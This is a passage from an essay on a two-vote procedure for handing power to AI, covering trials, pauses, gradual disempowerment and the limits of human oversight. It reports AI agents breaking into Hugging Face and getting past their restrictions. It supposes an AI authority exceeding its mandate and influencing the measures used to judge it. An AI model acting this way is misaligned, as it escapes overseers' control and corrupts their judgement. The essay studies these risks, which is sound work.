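One answer is to approve a particular system and require a new trial for each successor. By the second vote, the approved system would be two years old, and voters would reasonably ask why they should give lasting power to a system that was obviously out of date. It might also be too weak to police newer ones. If every successor restarted the trial and developers released one every few months, the second vote would never happen. Opponents of handover might be content with that, but it would make the promise of a second vote dishonest.

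The organisers could instead shorten the wait. MacAskill's suggestion of measuring time limits in computation would match the wait to the pace of AI, but people read, argue and campaign no faster than before. If the text allowed only one doubling, the second vote would come about four months after the start of the trial. Sweden's new rule requires that long just between a first parliamentary vote and an election.

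A trial also shows how people behave, including whether officials notice errors, whether the company reports faults promptly and whether anybody has the courage to press the stop button. This evidence would still be relevant two years later because institutions change slowly. The second body could learn a good deal from it about the quality of human oversight, but much less about the systems it would be handing power to.

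To keep the technical evidence current, developers would have to stop building more capable systems until the second vote, and one country cannot arrange that alone.

### Rivals who do not wait

A government that stopped for two years while a rival continued could end up facing systems that handle tasks 64 times as long as its own systems can. MacAskill's planned convention limits this danger by pausing for only a month, which the leading country might be able to risk. A pause long enough for two approvals would need an agreement between at least the United States and China.

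In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue, with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, in which the governments promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The United States calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and China calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The quoted passages contain no limit on what either country may build and no right to inspect.

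On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said a meeting in Shenzhen the following week would take the dialogue further. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The second aim would fit a ban on handover by default. But Bessent also said the two countries' interests would not always coincide, and President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

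Companies have sometimes paused on their own. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August that OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models, after further incidents in which agents got past their restrictions. On 30 September, Google announced a new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon.

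These pauses show that a company can stop when it is worried about its own systems, but they are poor evidence that companies would wait two years for a vote. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that in February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, and said it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Under this policy, a company is least likely to pause when the race is close.

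Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose building the capacity to halt AI development before anyone decides to use it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects advanced AI to cause human extinction by default. Their "Off Switch" is the technical, legal and institutional capacity to monitor dangerous AI work and enforce restrictions on it. Training the most advanced systems takes many thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors could count and monitor. Governments that doubt the danger might still want this capacity, since it would also help against terrorism. Once it existed, the world could halt development, perhaps for decades, until researchers had good reason to think work could safely resume.

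The illustrative procedure would need something like this before the first approval. Barnett and Scher also discuss a cruder form of enforcement, in which countries slow one another's progress by threatening sabotage. This requires little cooperation, but each country's projects must be secure enough to keep out terrorists and exposed enough for rivals to see and damage them. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high. Under a rule that depended on such threats, a dispute about compliance could lead to an attack.

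Chip inspectors can see whether someone is training a very large system, but not whether a government has handed over power to a system it already had. They could not tell from counting chips, for example, whether generals had begun to follow an AI system's recommendations every time. Verifying that would require access to military command rooms, which governments have good reasons to refuse.

Enforcement also carries the risk that the enforcing body will never give up its power, as Hanson feared would happen with a government that policed the long reflection. Barnett and Scher rate the danger of locking in a bad regime as moderate even under their preferred plan. The enforcing body's mandate should therefore expire unless members renew it, but if it lapsed during the wait, all members would be released from the wait at once.

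### Handover without a vote

All of this assumes that a handover begins with a proposal that someone can vote on. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control without any such moment. As AI replaces human work and thought, it could weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and the state. Some of that influence comes from explicit means, such as voting and consumer choice, and some exists because institutions need people. A government that depends on its citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. If AI systems did the work, elections could continue while their results mattered less and less.

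Suppose that each year a government hands AI systems a tenth of the major decisions that people still make. After seven years AI systems make just over half of all major decisions, though no single year looked like a handover. The default ban would not have applied, because nobody performed any of the acts it named.

Bentham's Bulldog, who favours a handover, compares a gradual one to the way each generation takes over from the last without anyone deciding that it should. The same essay suggests that giving digital minds economic and political rights would be a promising way to do it, since they could be so numerous that they would eventually make nearly all decisions. The ban in the illustrative procedure therefore has to cover voting rights for AI systems. Otherwise a government could change the second body by enrolling a billion new members with an interest in the result. But if some AI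 systems are conscious, excluding them from a decision that also settles their future is open to the same objection that black Southerners could make to votes on segregation that excluded them.

The limits of a trial can also fail. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes three ways a superhuman AI authority with a restricted mandate could come to govern more. Legislatures that see it do well may lawfully give it more fields. In a crisis it may exceed its mandate, and people approve afterwards because the intervention worked. And because the boundaries between fields are rarely clear, a system that allocates a river's water soon has good reasons to control the dams, then the power stations at the dams, and then the price of electricity.

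A partial remedy is to have gradual change trigger the procedure automatically. Every delegation of a public decision to AI could go on a register and lapse after a few years unless the legislature renewed it. If more than a quarter of major decisions were on the register, no government could delegate more until the world had voted. In the example above, the share would pass a quarter after three years.

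Officials who approve whatever the system recommends would still appear in the register as human decision-makers. Counting how often they depart from its advice would help, although a low number might only mean that the advice was good. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* discusses scoring human influence from 0 to 1 and acknowledges that any score depends on judgments about which forms of influence matter. A single score also does not show how influence is divided among people, and it could stay high if a few executives kept a great deal of control and everyone else had none. Kulveit and colleagues also propose ways to measure lost influence, but regard their remedies as stopgaps.

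Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that the decline would be so smooth. He argues that scenarios like the one Kulveit and colleagues describe include the feedback that speeds up the loss of control but leave out the feedback that would slow it. The societies in these scenarios move towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas real ones have unions, parties and angry voters. He borrows from the historian Alex Roland the idea that a technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it.

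This is a fair criticism, and strong opposition could prompt a vote where gradual change would not. But it does not show that opponents would win, and they would have less bargaining power once the economy no longer needed their labour. Jedlička himself expects upheaval. He thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could set it off, much as customers who fear that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Fixing a date for a vote on handover could have the same effect, because investors, armies and governments that expected a yes would start to act on it long before polling day.

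### What a second yes would prove

Suppose that the procedure survived these difficulties and the second body voted yes. How much that vote meant would depend on whether the body's members could judge what they were approving. Rost argues that theories of legitimate government rest on the assumption, which nobody had to state, that rulers and the people they govern have roughly comparable minds. He imagines an AI authority far more capable than any human institution. It has a limited mandate and tries to do its job, and people can override it and must reauthorise it at regular intervals.

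Experts already hold power over people who know less. A central bank understands monetary policy better than the legislators who oversee it, but the legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor and appoint a new one. If one of these checks is weak, another may still work. Rost argues that the checks fail together when a system is far more capable than its overseers, because they all depend on the overseers' ability to judge its performance. The law may still require reauthorisation, but it becomes nominal if citizens cannot meaningfully contest what the system does.

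He gives two reasons why people might not understand an AI system's decisions. Its reasoning may be hidden, in which case better tools could reveal it, or people may be unable to follow the reasoning even with full access. Publishing the evidence during the wait helps only in the first case.

People trust surgeons without following their reasoning, so perhaps citizens could judge an AI authority by its record. Rost thinks this is the most promising route to legitimacy. But a far more capable system might change conditions so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it. It might also foresee how people would measure its success and influence the measures. The river trial allows a comparison because officials run the same river without the systems the following year, although one dry year could spoil it. Nobody could make the same comparison for a system that had governed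 the whole world economy for a decade.

Rost anticipates the objection that his choice of tests guarantees his result. He takes them from democratic theory, which values reasons that citizens can follow, so an authority beyond their understanding was bound to fail. He replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks largely pass the accountability test, for example, while algorithms that advise judges on sentencing partly fail the legitimacy test. This shows that the tests don't condemn everything, but it won't persuade someone who thinks that only good outcomes matter, a view that Bentham's Bulldog finds plausible. Rost's better argument against that view is that judging a system by its outcomes requires a standard, and a way of noticing failure, that don't depend on the system being judged.

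Suppose that each vote approves 80 per cent of good proposals and 20 per cent of bad ones. A good proposal is then four times as likely as a bad one to pass a single vote, and sixteen times as likely to pass two independent votes. If voters cannot tell good proposals from bad ones, both kinds are equally likely to pass, however many votes are held. Further votes would still stop some bad proposals, but they would also stop the same share of good ones.

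A second yes would still show that people who had seen the trial, and had then lived without the systems for a year, were willing to go on based on what they could observe. It could not show how the systems would behave once nobody was able to remove them, because every trial ends before that point.

Rost suggests restricting AI authority to fields in which people can judge the outcomes, and having several systems check one another. Sharing a river's water might be such a field, but a permanent transfer of control over humanity's future would not be, because it would affect the values and abilities of the people who were supposed to judge its outcomes.

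Voters would need much less knowledge to refuse. They do not have to understand a system to decide against being governed by it.
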